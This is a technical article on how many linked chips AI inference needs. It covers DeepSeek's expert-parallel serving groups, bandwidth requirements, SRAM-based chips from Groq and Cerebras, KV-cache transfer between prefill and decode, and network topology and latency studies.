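The cloud provider Atlas Cloud reproduces DeepSeek's 2025 description of its own service in *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. DeepSeek's reason for using wide groups matches the calculation above. Only 8 of 256 experts are active per layer, so the total batch has to be extremely large before each expert gets enough tokens. Each group also held copies of 32 experts to relieve the busiest ones. The 32 prefill GPUs therefore shared 288 experts per layer, or 9 each. With the same number of copies, the 144 decode GPUs would hold only 2 each.

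Huawei's CloudMatrix384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips in one scale-up network. In Huawei's tests with DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, a decode group used 160 chips. Each chip has two processors, and each of the 320 processors held one expert per layer. The system generated 1,943 tokens per second per chip with a limit of 50 milliseconds per token. Lowering the limit to 15 milliseconds required smaller batches and reduced the rate to 538 tokens per second per chip.

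The 2026 figures come from DeepInfer, the serving software that DeepSeek released in October. Riley (2026) reports in *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services* that one DeepSeek cluster processes 155 trillion tokens a day. *DeepSeek 又一开源重器！深挖 DeepInfer 究竟藏着多少技术狠活？*, from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), gives group sizes of 2 to 8 GPUs for prefill and 64 to 128 for decode. At those sizes, the 64 prefill GPUs in the table would form at least eight groups. DeepSeek's prefill groups have become much smaller since 2025, while its decode groups are still large.

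DeepSeek also runs V4.1-Flash on Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips. These chips already serve a large number of its users, according to a December statement from DeepSeek that the Chinese financial site 金融界 carried as *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026). With prompts averaging 98,000 tokens, half of the answers start within 277 milliseconds, and a user then receives 138 tokens per second.

Smaller groups of chips can also serve these models. vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes how the company DaoCloud served GLM-5.2, another Chinese mixture-of-experts model, on 24 B300 GPUs. With four prefill instances and one decode instance, DaoCloud met its target of an average of at most 20 milliseconds per output token. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) covers groups of 16 and 32 H20s, an older GPU with less memory and slower arithmetic than the Blackwell generation.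 NVIDIA points to larger setups for the V4 models that scale to more than 100 GPUs.

### How much bandwidth is enough?

*DeepSeek-V4* derives how much bandwidth a chip needs to overlap all the traffic between experts with calculations.

Sending one token to one expert and back takes 3 bytes for each of the h numbers in its row. The expert then multiplies the row by three matrices of h × d numbers, where d is the expert's inner width. Each matrix entry takes two FLOP:

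FLOP per byte = 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d

The row width cancels out. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the expert width d is 3,072, so each byte of traffic comes with 6,144 FLOP of arithmetic. A bandwidth of 1 GB/s is therefore enough for about 6.1 TFLOP/s. *DeepSeek-V4* concludes that more bandwidth than this brings diminishing returns, and recommends that chip makers aim for this balance. Narrower experts need more bandwidth because they do less arithmetic with each row they receive.

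To run at its 8-bit peak of 4,500 TFLOP/s, a GB200 chip needs 4,500 ÷ 6.144 ≈ 730 GB/s in each direction. Its NVLink connection provides 900 GB/s, which is enough. A 100 GB/s scale-out connection supports only about 610 TFLOP/s, or 14% of the peak.

In the earlier example with 256 tokens per chip, each chip sends about 2 GB per decode step. This takes 2.2 milliseconds over NVLink, less than the 2.8 milliseconds the arithmetic takes. Over the scale-out network it would take 20 milliseconds, more than the 12 milliseconds a group of 8 chips needs to read its weights. Spreading the experts across racks could therefore add more time than it saves.

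The scale-out network performs somewhat better in practice than this comparison suggests. No chip sustains its peak speed, and at 40% utilization a GB200 chip needs only about 290 GB/s. Some experts are also on nearby chips, which reduces traffic on the scale-out network, and senders can reduce it further by avoiding duplicate copies.

Xu and colleagues estimate the required bandwidth from a time limit instead. In their example, each chip in a group of 64 dispatches 512 tokens of DeepSeek-V3, and all the selected experts are on other chips. With 16-bit numbers in both directions, dispatch and combine together transfer 117 MB per chip in each layer. If this exchange can add at most 1 millisecond to each layer, each chip needs 117 GB/s, and a limit of 0.5 milliseconds raises that to 235 GB/s. Xu and colleagues put the total for the group at 7.5 to 15 TB/s.

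Their time limit is generous for decode. Over 58 layers, it allows 29 to 58 milliseconds of waiting per step, whereas DaoCloud's target for an entire step was 20 milliseconds per token. A fast service would need smaller batches, more bandwidth, or to overlap part of the traffic with computation. Sending the rows to the experts in 8 bits would lower the requirement by a quarter, though.

### Doing both at once

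The V4 rule only works if calculation and communication happen at the same time. Normally, a chip runs dispatch, the expert calculations and combine as separate programs, called kernels. The arithmetic units are then idle during dispatch, and the network is idle during the calculations.

DeepSeek fused these stages into a single kernel and divided each chip's experts into small groups called waves. The chip starts calculating the first wave once that wave's tokens have arrived, while the second wave's tokens are still in transit. It then calculates the second wave while the first wave's results travel back.

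On NVIDIA and Huawei chips, the fused kernel was 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as good separate kernels for general inference, and up to 1.96 times as fast for workloads where low latency matters most. But it runs arithmetic, memory and network at full load together, so a chip can reach its power limit and slow down.

### How much time goes into communication

In the clearest measurement, which Liu and colleagues cite from the AI search company Perplexity, DeepSeek-V3 ran on 128 GPUs in H100 servers. Dispatch and combine took about 60% of each layer's time when the chips did not overlap communication with calculation. Even when they alternated between two halves of the batch, calculating for one while exchanging data for the other, they spent 32% of the time waiting for communication.

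These two percentages suggest that the network was the bottleneck. Suppose a layer first took 100 microseconds, 60 for communication and 40 for calculation. If those 40 microseconds make up the remaining 68% of the layer's time after overlap, the layer takes about 59 microseconds, almost the same as the communication alone. Overlap had therefore hidden nearly as much communication time as it could, and only less traffic or a faster network would have sped up the layer further.

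DeepSeek found that in each layer of its V4 models, communication took less total time than calculation, so a fused kernel could hide the communication by overlapping the two.

*Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (Yuan, Xi and Liu, 2026) reports a much higher share, with waiting for communication taking 90 to 96% of the time in simulations of four current models on 32 GPUs. The simulated workloads were simplified, with hardly any overlap between communication and computation, and many of the setups used tensor parallelism across servers, which is slow. Splitting each layer 16 ways took about four times as long as splitting it 2 ways and spreading the experts over 16 groups. The simulation is therefore more useful for comparing setups than for estimating how long a real service waits.

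With very few tokens, bandwidth hardly matters. Li and colleagues note that the data for a handful of tokens could cross NVLink in less than a microsecond, but a round trip takes tens of microseconds. The chips spend most of that time signaling that the data is complete. If communication took 30 microseconds per layer, it would add about 1.8 milliseconds to every step of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 61 layers.

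Li and colleagues at NVIDIA shortened this delay by letting each chip write tokens directly into the other chips' memory without announcing them first. Dispatch and combine ran 1.2 to 3 times as fast as with DeepSeek's DeepEP. Their version of the expert layer also outperformed DeepSeek's fused kernel for up to 128 tokens per GPU.

### The group has to keep in step

Tokens do not spread evenly over the experts. If one expert receives many more tokens than the rest, its chip has more work, and the other chips have to wait for its results. vLLM counts the tokens that each expert receives and regularly moves or copies experts to balance the load, without restarting the model.

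The chips in a group also have to make matching communication calls, so some can't start processing new prompts (prefill) while others continue to decode. According to 雷峰网, DeepInfer has the chips vote on what to do next. If the vote is for prefill and a chip has no prompt to process, it runs an empty step to keep the communication calls in the same order.

As in training, one slow chip delays its whole group, but in serving this affects only that group's users.

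### A serving group and a training run

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 GPUs, many more than it used in each group serving the model. The prefill group had 32 GPUs, or 1/64 as many, and the decode group had 144, or about 1/14. The 320 GPUs in the 2024 report were less than a sixth of the training total.

The gap is much wider for the largest training runs, because more training computation requires more chips, while the size of a serving group depends on the model's layout. A 100-day training run of GPT-6 Astra's size needs about 121,000 GB200 chips. In serving, once each chip holds only one expert per layer, an operator can spread the experts further only by adding copies or splitting them up. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reaches that point at 384 chips and Kimi K3, with 896 experts per layer, at 896. The reading times above show that most of the benefit comes with far fewer chips.

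The traffic per chip does not show the same gap. In Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B, each GPU sent about 20 GB over the scale-out network per 6.2-second step, an average of 3.2 GB/s. The DeepSeek deployment on 96 H100s could reach nearly nine times that rate per GPU. Llama is a dense model, though, and training a mixture-of-experts model adds the same kind of traffic between experts.

An operator could also serve models on those 121,000 GB200 chips without the fast links between racks that the training run needs. The chips would fill about 1,680 racks of 72. Each rack could run its own decode group on 64 chips, keeping all the traffic between experts on NVLink, and use the other eight chips for prefill.

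## Why do SRAM-based inference chips work in hundreds?

Six current GPUs have enough memory for the weights of Kimi K3, but the same weights would fill about 3,120 Groq 3 LPUs (language processing units), the inference chips that NVIDIA now sells alongside its GPUs. An LPU keeps the weights in SRAM on the processor itself, which is much faster than the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to a GPU's processor but holds very little.

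### Fast memory and large memory

SRAM usually stores each bit in a circuit of six transistors, on the same silicon as the arithmetic units. HBM is a stack of separate memory chips that use only one transistor and one capacitor per bit. SRAM therefore takes up far more silicon for the same amount of data, but the data travels only a tiny distance, and a processor can read from many small blocks of SRAM at once. The table uses the final bandwidth of the Rubin GPU, not the 22 TB/s that NVIDIA first announced.

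| Chip | Main memory | Bandwidth | Time to read all of it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin GPU | 288 GB of HBM | 19.2 TB/s | 15,000 microseconds |
| Groq's first chip | 230 MB of SRAM | 80 TB/s | 2.9 microseconds |
| Groq 3 LPU | 500 MB of SRAM | 150 TB/s | 3.3 microseconds |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB of SRAM | 21,000 TB/s | 2.1 microseconds |

Reading speed limits decode because, as Cerebras (2024) points out, generating 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes through the model, and each pass has to read all the parameters. For a model that uses all its parameters for every token, this limits the speed for each user:

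tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

A model with 70 billion parameters takes 70 GB at one byte per parameter, so a single Rubin GPU can generate at most about 274 tokens per second for one user. Checking several predicted tokens in one pass can raise this limit. Serving more users at once increases the total output but doesn't make any one answer faster. Splitting the model over more GPUs adds bandwidth, but the latency of the exchanges between them offsets part of the gain.

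Memory bandwidth has been falling further behind computing speed for years. The 64-bit computing speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*).

### Counting Groq's first chips

Groq, a startup founded a decade ago, built its first chip with no external memory at all. Groq (2024) lists 230 MB of SRAM per chip, so the minimum for the 70-billion-parameter model is:

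70 GB ÷ 0.23 GB ≈ 305 chips

At two bytes per parameter, Llama 2 70B would need 609 chips to hold its weights. Groq ran it on 576 chips with 8-bit weights, according to a Groq engineer cited in TinyML's *Real-Time AI with Groq's LPU*. SemiAnalysis also reports 576 chips for Mixtral, arranged as eight racks of nine servers with eight chips each.

The 576 chips have 132 GB of memory in total, less than two H100s. After the weights, 62 GB remain for the KV cache, activations and everything else. Llama 2 70B needs about 1.3 GB of cache for a conversation of 4,096 tokens, the longest it supports, so at most 46 such conversations fit. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) tested a single rack of 72 chips and found that a model with 7 billion parameters was nearly the largest that fit at 16 bits.

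In return, users got very fast answers. Groq (2023) announced more than 300 tokens per second per user for Llama 2 70B, roughly ten times the speed of an H100 according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

### How the chips pass data along

Llama 2 70B has 80 layers, so spreading it over 576 chips gives each layer about seven. The chips that share a layer combine their partial results and pass the resulting activations to the chips that hold the next layer. Meanwhile, the chips for other layers can work on other users' tokens.

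These transfers need little bandwidth. A row of 8,192 numbers takes up 16 kilobytes, so a user who receives 300 tokens per second generates about 5 MB/s of traffic from one layer to the next. For 46 such users, the total is about 230 MB/s.

Latency is the harder problem. In OpenAI's Ethernet network, a tiny message between GPUs on the same switch takes about 5 microseconds. Two exchanges per layer at that latency would add 0.8 milliseconds to every token, about a quarter of the 3.3 milliseconds that each token took on Groq's system. At 3,000 tokens per second, the exchanges alone would take more than twice the time available for each token.

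Groq reduces the delay by planning every transfer before the model runs. The compiler, the program that translates the model into instructions for the chips, fixes when each piece of data leaves, which link it takes and when it arrives. The chips therefore don't have to request data, confirm that it is ready or wait for a free link. NVIDIA explains that in the current version, data moves in 320-byte pieces, and a chip can send each piece as soon as it has computed it. Each LPU also forwards data for others, so the LPUs need no separate switches between them.

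This only works while the timing is predictable. GPUs do not run on such a schedule, so NVIDIA bridges them to the LPUs with a programmable chip, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026).

### Cerebras leaves the wafer whole

Chip makers normally print many copies of a chip on a silicon wafer and then cut them apart. Cerebras prints 84 identical sections, wires them together and uses the whole wafer as one processor. It fits a 20-billion-parameter model on one wafer and a 70-billion-parameter model on four, both with 16-bit weights. Those four wafers contain 336 sections, similar to the number of Groq chips. Whether they count as four chips or several hundred depends mostly on whether the manufacturer cuts up the wafers.

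Most of the traffic stays on the wafer, where the connections carry 26.7 million GB/s in total, but only 150 GB/s can leave it. *Cerebras* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) explains that all 84 sections of the wafer must have the same design, so adding link circuits at the edge would mean adding them in the middle too, where they couldn't connect to anything outside.

Wafers have too little outside bandwidth for tensor parallelism between them to be practical, so Cerebras gives each wafer a block of consecutive layers and passes only activations from one to the next. Sending a 16-kilobyte row of activations takes about 0.1 microseconds, plus 5 microseconds of latency. Loading 44 GB of new weights would take 0.3 seconds, so the weights have to stay on the wafer.

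Larger models are harder to serve this way. Every extra wafer adds latency to every token, and keeping all the wafers busy takes more users, whose KV caches use memory that the weights also need. Newer manufacturing processes hardly help, because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. Cerebras' second-generation wafer had 40 GB and its third has 44 GB. Xie and colleagues calculate that 24 CS-3 systems, which have one wafer each, cost as much as five GB300 racks. The wafers have about 1 TB of memory in total, and the racks have about 100 TB.

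The CS-4, which Cerebras (2026) announced in August, puts three wafers in a rack. Each wafer still has 44 GB of SRAM, but its off-wafer bandwidth has doubled to 300 GB/s and the latency between wafers is as low as 2 microseconds. Cerebras projects more than 1,000 tokens per second for models with over 10 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of a 10-trillion-parameter model would fill 114 wafers. Passing a token through all of them would add 0.23 milliseconds of latency, out of the 1 millisecond available per token at 1,000 tokens per second. The old latency between wafers would have added 0.57 milliseconds.

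That projection extrapolates from Cerebras' internal tests, but the wafers already serve a frontier model. OpenAI's Ultrafast mode, which started in August, runs GPT-5.6 Sol on them about 14 times as fast as usual, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*.

### NVIDIA's rack of 256 LPUs

In December 2025, NVIDIA licensed Groq's inference technology for a reported $20 billion, and Groq's founder and core engineers joined NVIDIA. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* notes that the license is non-exclusive. The first product is the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 LPUs that NVIDIA declared in full production in August 2026. Nebius was the first AI cloud to adopt it.

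The table compares the rack with the Vera Rubin NVL72, using figures from NVIDIA. The NVL72 bandwidths are based on the final specifications of its GPUs, so they are lower than those NVIDIA announced earlier.

| | Groq 3 LPX | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 256 LPUs | 72 GPUs |
| SRAM or HBM in the rack | 128 GB | 20.7 TB |
| Bandwidth of that memory | 40 PB/s | 1.4 PB/s |
| Scale-up bandwidth per chip | 2.5 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
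| Scale-up bandwidth of the rack | 640 TB/s | 216 TB/s |

Each LPU has 96 links of 112 Gb/s, which give it about five sixths of a Rubin GPU's scale-up bandwidth, although the GPU has 576 times as much memory. Fast links between chips therefore do not prove that a system is for training. The LPX rack also has 12 TB of ordinary server memory (DDR5), which is much slower than the SRAM.

The testing company Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second, or about 290 microseconds per token, for Gemma 4 31B on an LPX system with 100,000-token prompts. A full rack could read the model's weights at 16 bits in less than 2 microseconds, so memory bandwidth no longer limited the speed. Most of the time must have gone into arithmetic and exchanges between chips. NVIDIA credits tensor parallelism for much of the speed, so the traffic included many small collectives as well as rows passed down a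 chain.

Higher speed for each user reduces total output. ServeTheHome reports that one rack generates 11,000 tokens per second with this model, which would be enough for only about three users at the measured speed.

### Pairing LPUs with GPUs

NVIDIA sells the LPX as an addition to its GPU racks and describes three ways to divide the work.

| Method | GPUs | LPUs | Data sent between the racks |
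|---|---|---|---|
| Split by phase | Prefill | Decode | KV cache, once per turn of the conversation |
| Split within layers | Prefill, and attention during decode | Feed-forward parts, including experts | Activations, back and forth for every token |
| Draft and check | The large model, which checks the drafts | A small model that predicts the next tokens | Draft tokens and corrections |

Splitting within layers leaves the KV cache in the GPUs' large memory, so the LPUs only have to hold the feed-forward weights. But the GPU and LPU racks have to be close together. NVIDIA's target of about 400 tokens per second per user for a model with 2 trillion parameters allows 2.5 milliseconds per token. If the model had 61 layers, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each layer would have 41 microseconds for attention, the feed-forward part and both trips between the racks. One kilometer of fiber would add 5 microseconds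 to each trip.

A model of that size would also need several LPX racks. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 1 TB, which would require eight racks with a total of 2,048 LPUs if nearly all the weights are in the feed-forward parts. NVIDIA projects 35 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB200 rack at this speed. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* questioned how many chips the largest models would need, since 128 GB per rack "isn't a lot".

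Cerebras is moving toward a similar arrangement, in which Amazon's Trainium chips or AMD's Helios racks handle prefill and its own wafers handle decode. Ma and Patterson argued in January that SRAM alone is not enough for language models, and that both Groq and Cerebras had to add external memory later. The new pairings support that view, since the partner chips supply the memory capacity that SRAM lacks.

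### Many chips in one replica

SRAM-based chips are an exception to the rule that inference needs few chips. One replica of a medium-sized model can take hundreds of them, and one of a very large model can take thousands. A replica can also have a lot of computing power. The 13 LPX racks needed to hold all of Kimi K3 have a combined 8-bit peak of about 4.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, equal to that of 910 GB200 chips. A 100-day training run of GPT-6 Astra's size would still use more than 100 times as many GB200 chips, about 121,000.

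During inference, tokens move through the layers in order and any collectives stay within the replica, whereas training replicas also have to combine their gradients at every step.

### Can SRAM chips train models?

SRAM-based chips can be used for training, and Groq described its first multi-chip system as suitable for both training and inference, but their small memory capacity is an obstacle. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state of Llama 3.1 405B would fill 12,960 Groq 3 LPUs, compared with 81 H100s. SRAM's extra bandwidth would help little, because training uses each weight for thousands of tokens every time a chip reads it. A developer could keep part of the training state in the LPX rack's DDR5, but NVIDIA markets the LPX for inference and its Rubin GPUs for both training and inference.

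Cerebras sells its wafers for training, according to its *Prospectus Summary*. It uses weight streaming, which Converge Digest describes as a way to run models larger than the on-chip memory. External memory holds the weights and sends them to the wafers one layer at a time, and the wafers send gradients back.

At 150 GB/s, streaming the 16-bit weights of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 0.9 seconds. In decode, a user would wait that long for every token. In training, a wafer can process 100,000 tokens each time the weights are streamed. The forward pass for those tokens takes about 2.2 seconds at 40% utilization, so the wafer can receive the next weights while it computes.

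Cerebras designed the CS-3 for clusters of up to 2,048 systems, with up to 1.2 petabytes of external memory, according to Wccftech's *Cerebras Intros 3rd Gen Wafer-Scale Chip For AI*. The advertised speed of 125 PFLOP/s per wafer (1 PFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) assumes the wafer can skip seven of every eight operations because they involve zeros. Xie and colleagues put the speed without skipping at 15.6 PFLOP/s. At that lower speed and 40% utilization, a full cluster could do 10²⁶ FLOP, Anthropic's upper figure for most of its 2026 models, in about 90 days.

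## Is inference coming to need the same networks as training?

Ma and Patterson point out that before large language models, inference in data centers usually ran on one chip, while training needed a supercomputer. Serving a model now often takes dozens of linked chips, or hundreds if they are SRAM-based, which is still far fewer than a large training run uses. Inference chips have about as much bandwidth as training chips. Traffic between the groups of chips that serve a model is much lighter than in training, even though many operators now send KV caches across the network.

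### Sending the KV cache from prefill to decode

Prefill mainly needs fast arithmetic and decode mainly needs fast memory, so most large deployments run them on separate chips. Operators can then choose the hardware, batch size and group size that suit each phase, but the prefill chips must send the KV cache they compute to the decode chips.

In DeepSeek-V3, the cache takes up 70,272 bytes for every token of the prompt, according to Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*. The token itself is one of 129,280 possible numbers, which takes just over 2 bytes. For a prompt of 128,000 tokens, the cache comes to:

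128,000 × 70,272 bytes ≈ 9.0 GB

Delivering it within half a second takes 18 GB/s, or 144 Gb/s. The table compares four models, using cache sizes from Zhao and colleagues for the first three and from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) for the last.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens | Time at 400 Gb/s | Time at 10 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516,096 bytes | 66 GB | 1.3 s | 53 s |
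| Qwen-2.5 72B | 327,680 bytes | 42 GB | 0.8 s | 34 s |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70,272 bytes | 9.0 GB | 0.2 s | 7 s |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | 0.11 GB | 0.002 s | 0.09 s |

The table leaves out DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's separate cache for the most recent tokens because that cache doesn't grow with the prompt. The rest of the model's cache is so small because several layers share the same entries and most of the numbers are stored in 4 bits.

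These times assume that the transfer starts after prefill has finished. In practice, the chips can send the cache for one layer while they compute the next, so the link only has to keep up with prefill:

bandwidth needed = cache size ÷ prefill time

*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, gives the rate at which prefill produces cache for several models on servers with eight H200 GPUs. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, MiniMax-M2.5, which keeps a full cache in every layer, produces 60 Gb/s per server. Ring-2.5-1T, a larger model that keeps a full cache in only one layer out of eight, produces 2.6 Gb/s. Its rate falls to 1.5 Gb/s at 128,000 tokens, because the prefill time grows faster than the cache. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs running only prefill would send about 1.8 Tb/s, which a few ordinary fiber connections between data centers could carry.

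The Moonshot and Tsinghua researchers also modeled a service with its chips in two clusters. In one, 32 H200s handled prompts longer than about 19,400 tokens. In the other, 64 slower H20s handled shorter prompts and all the decoding. Sending the caches between the clusters used an average of 13 Gb/s on a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. The service could handle 54% more requests than 96 H20s in one cluster, but only about 15% more for the same money, since H200s cost more. The researchers calculated these results from measured speeds, and they warn that real traffic arrives in bursts.

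Such bursts mean that operators need spare capacity. In *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?*, Prasanna (2026) simulated a link on which transfers arrive at random. At 70% average use, the longest 1% of waits were about seven times the transfer time, and at 90% use they were more than 20 times the transfer time. Prasanna works for a network operator, which benefits if customers buy more bandwidth, but also finds that many cases don't need it. A decode site can recompute a cache from the prompt instead of receiving it. For a 70-billion-parameter model with a cache the size of Qwen's, recomputing on an H100 is faster if the link carries less than about 9 Gb/s.

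Splitting the phases can save time on slow links too. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* considers a setup with older NVIDIA A100s for prefill and a rack of Groq chips for decode, linked by 25 Gb/s Ethernet. For each prompt token, the A100s save at least 2 milliseconds of prefill compared with the Groq rack alone, while sending the cache takes at most 0.21 milliseconds. The split is slower than using only the A100s when the prompt is long and the answer short, because the faster decode then saves less time than the transfer takes.

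Some network engineers expect much heavier traffic. In *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Inference Serving Network Fabrics*, a draft standard for testing these networks, Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues (2026) call cache transfer "the defining fabric workload for inference serving". They expect thousands of simultaneous requests to produce several terabytes per second. On the largest cluster in their proposed tests, which has 8,192 GPUs, the load per GPU would be small even though the total sounds like training. Spread over all the GPUs, 3 TB/s is 0.37 GB/s each, less than 1% of what a 400 Gb/s port can carry.

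### Long prompts and larger groups

A stronger argument for convergence is that prompts are getting longer. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, Carson and colleagues, 2026) cites a median starting prompt of about 96,000 tokens for coding agents. Operators can shorten the wait for the first token by splitting prefill over more chips, but the chips then have to exchange large activations in every layer, as in training.

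Madhavan and colleagues simulated inference on up to 1,152 GPUs. They compared today's racks, where copper links join 72 GPUs, with a system where optical links join all 1,152 and give each GPU four times the scale-up bandwidth. For a model similar to DeepSeek-R1 on B300 GPUs, the optical links made prefill up to 2.9 times as fast with prompts of 128,000 tokens and up to 2.3 times as fast with prompts of a million tokens.

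These are the best results from a range of setups, and the simulated optical hardware is based on figures for a product from the company Lightmatter. The gain was also 2.6 times for prompts of 1,000 tokens, where the GPUs fit in one rack anyway. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the higher bandwidth per GPU, and less from the larger group.

DeepSeek has instead moved to prefill groups of only 2 to 8 GPUs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also needs less computation in prefill because it activates 8 billion parameters per token, half as many as in decode. Very large prefill groups help a service answer very long prompts quickly, but a service can run without them.

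### A study of four networks

Even if inference uses many linked chips, it may not need the most expensive links. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving*, compared four ways to connect 64 chips for decode:

- **Scale-up:** switches join all the chips at 450 GB/s per chip, the NVLink speed of an H100.
- **Scale-out:** the chips are in ordinary servers, with 50 GB/s per chip between servers.
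- **3D torus:** each chip divides its 450 GB/s among its six neighbors.
- **3D full mesh:** the chips form a 4 × 4 × 4 block, and each has direct links to all nine others in line with it.

The torus and the full mesh need no switches, so they are cheaper, but some data has to pass through other chips on the way.

The researchers, from the University of California, Berkeley, timed the calculations for DeepSeek-V3 on a single GPU. They estimated communication times from measurements on up to 32 H100s, and costs from catalog prices and electricity use over three years. They then calculated how many tokens each network could deliver for its cost, under limits of 15, 40 and 100 milliseconds per token and with contexts of 512 and 4,096 tokens.

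The switchless networks delivered 20.6 to 56.2% more for their cost than the scale-up network, and the full mesh was the best choice in every case. The scale-up network was the fastest, but often by very little. Chips can overlap communication with computation, and once communication takes less time than computation, a faster network hardly helps.

For the same reason, the scale-up network had more bandwidth than it needed. Reducing it from 450 GB/s per chip to 150 or 300 was usually the most cost-effective choice, and improved throughput per dollar by 6 to 27%. But 50 GB/s was too slow in most cases, and the scale-out network was a poor choice throughout. The study therefore suggests that inference needs less bandwidth than NVIDIA provides, but still several times as much as ordinary links between servers provide.

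The model's predictions were within 10% of measured speeds on real H100 systems, but the researchers could check only switched networks this way. They also left out prefill and cache transfers and used one language model with short contexts. In their calculations, longer contexts reduced the need for bandwidth because the caches filled the memory, leaving room for fewer users, who generated less traffic. A model with a cache as small as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's could serve many users even at long contexts, so its need for bandwidth might not fall.

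Choi and colleagues add a caveat about NVIDIA's Rubin generation, which they assumed would have 6.6 times the memory bandwidth of an H100 but only 4 times the link bandwidth. Computation would then speed up more than the exchanges between chips, leaving less computation time in which to hide them. With short contexts and a limit of 10 milliseconds per token, the torus and full mesh would need 3,600 GB/s per chip to match the scale-up network, twice the link bandwidth assumed for Rubin. The mismatch is slightly larger in NVIDIA's final specifications, which give Rubin about 5.7 times the memory bandwidth and 3.3 times the link bandwidth of an H100.

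### Latency or bandwidth?

Ma and Patterson argue that inference needs networks with low latency more than high bandwidth, because the messages in decode are often small.

Latency can account for nearly all of the time an all-reduce takes during inference. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers with two all-reduces each, or 160 per token. If four GB200 GPUs decode for one user, each sends about 25 kilobytes per all-reduce, which takes 0.03 microseconds over NVLink. *Every Microsecond Matters* (2026) measured an average of 11.0 microseconds for small all-reduces with NVIDIA's standard method. A faster program cut the average to 2.37 microseconds.

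| Change | Time saved per token |
|---|---|
| Twice the bandwidth | 160 × 0.014 µs ≈ 2 µs |
| The faster all-reduce | 160 × 8.6 µs ≈ 1,400 µs |

In a test with this model, the faster program reduced the time between tokens by 8.7%.

The advantage shrinks when the GPUs decode for many users at once. At about 400 tokens per step, the transfers would take 11 microseconds, as long as the latency. With the faster program, the two are equal at about 90 tokens, so reducing latency makes bandwidth matter at smaller batch sizes. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) also finds that latency dominates in small batches and bandwidth in large ones.

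In mixture-of-experts models, decoding speed also depends on the link between chips. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast DeepSeek-V3 could decode if every chip held one expert per layer, processed 32 tokens at a time and was limited only by bandwidth. The table adds the fixed start-up times that Choi and colleagues found for collectives on H100 servers, about 26.5 microseconds between servers and 5.9 within a server.

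| | 50 GB/s, between servers | 900 GB/s, within a rack |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer time, dispatch and combine | 121 µs | 6.7 µs |
| Start-up time, dispatch and combine | 53 µs | 12 µs |
| Most tokens per second per user, bandwidth only | 67 | 1,200 |
| Most tokens per second per user, with start-up time | 47 | 440 |

Between servers, transfers take more than twice as long as start-up, so more bandwidth would help most. Within a rack, start-up takes longer than the transfer, so Ma and Patterson's argument applies. Their argument is therefore strongest for systems that already have a lot of bandwidth. A GB200 rack may also have lower start-up times than an H100 server, which would raise the last figure.

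Ma and Patterson suggest using switches that add up partial results and networks with fewer hops between chips. They also suggest that if a message is late, a serving system could use an earlier result or made-up data instead, provided the answers remain good enough.

### Separate chips for training and inference

Google has put some of these ideas into practice. In April 2026, it announced two versions of its eighth-generation TPU, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. The 8i shows that Google was willing to build a chip based on Ma and Patterson's view, but it is not independent support for that view because both of them work at the company.

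The table compares both TPUs with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that NVIDIA sells for training and inference. The TPU figures come from Gupta and Mugazambi, except for the bandwidth per chip. The 8i's bandwidth comes from *Our eighth generation TPUs*, by Google's Vahdat, and the 8t's comes from ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*.

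| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Training | Inference | Both |
| Scale-up bandwidth per chip | 2.4 TB/s | 2.4 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| Largest group on scale-up links | 9,600 chips | 1,152 chips | 72 chips |
| Layout of these links | 3D torus | Boardfly | Switches |
| Memory per chip | 216 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |

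Boardfly is Google's name for a layout with many direct links. Each board has four chips, eight boards connect directly to each other to form a group, and optical switches join up to 36 groups. In a system of 1,024 chips, data takes at most 7 hops, compared with 16 in a torus. Google says this improves latency by up to 50% when chips exchange a lot of data. The 8i also has a special circuit for collectives, which reduces their on-chip latency by up to a factor of five.

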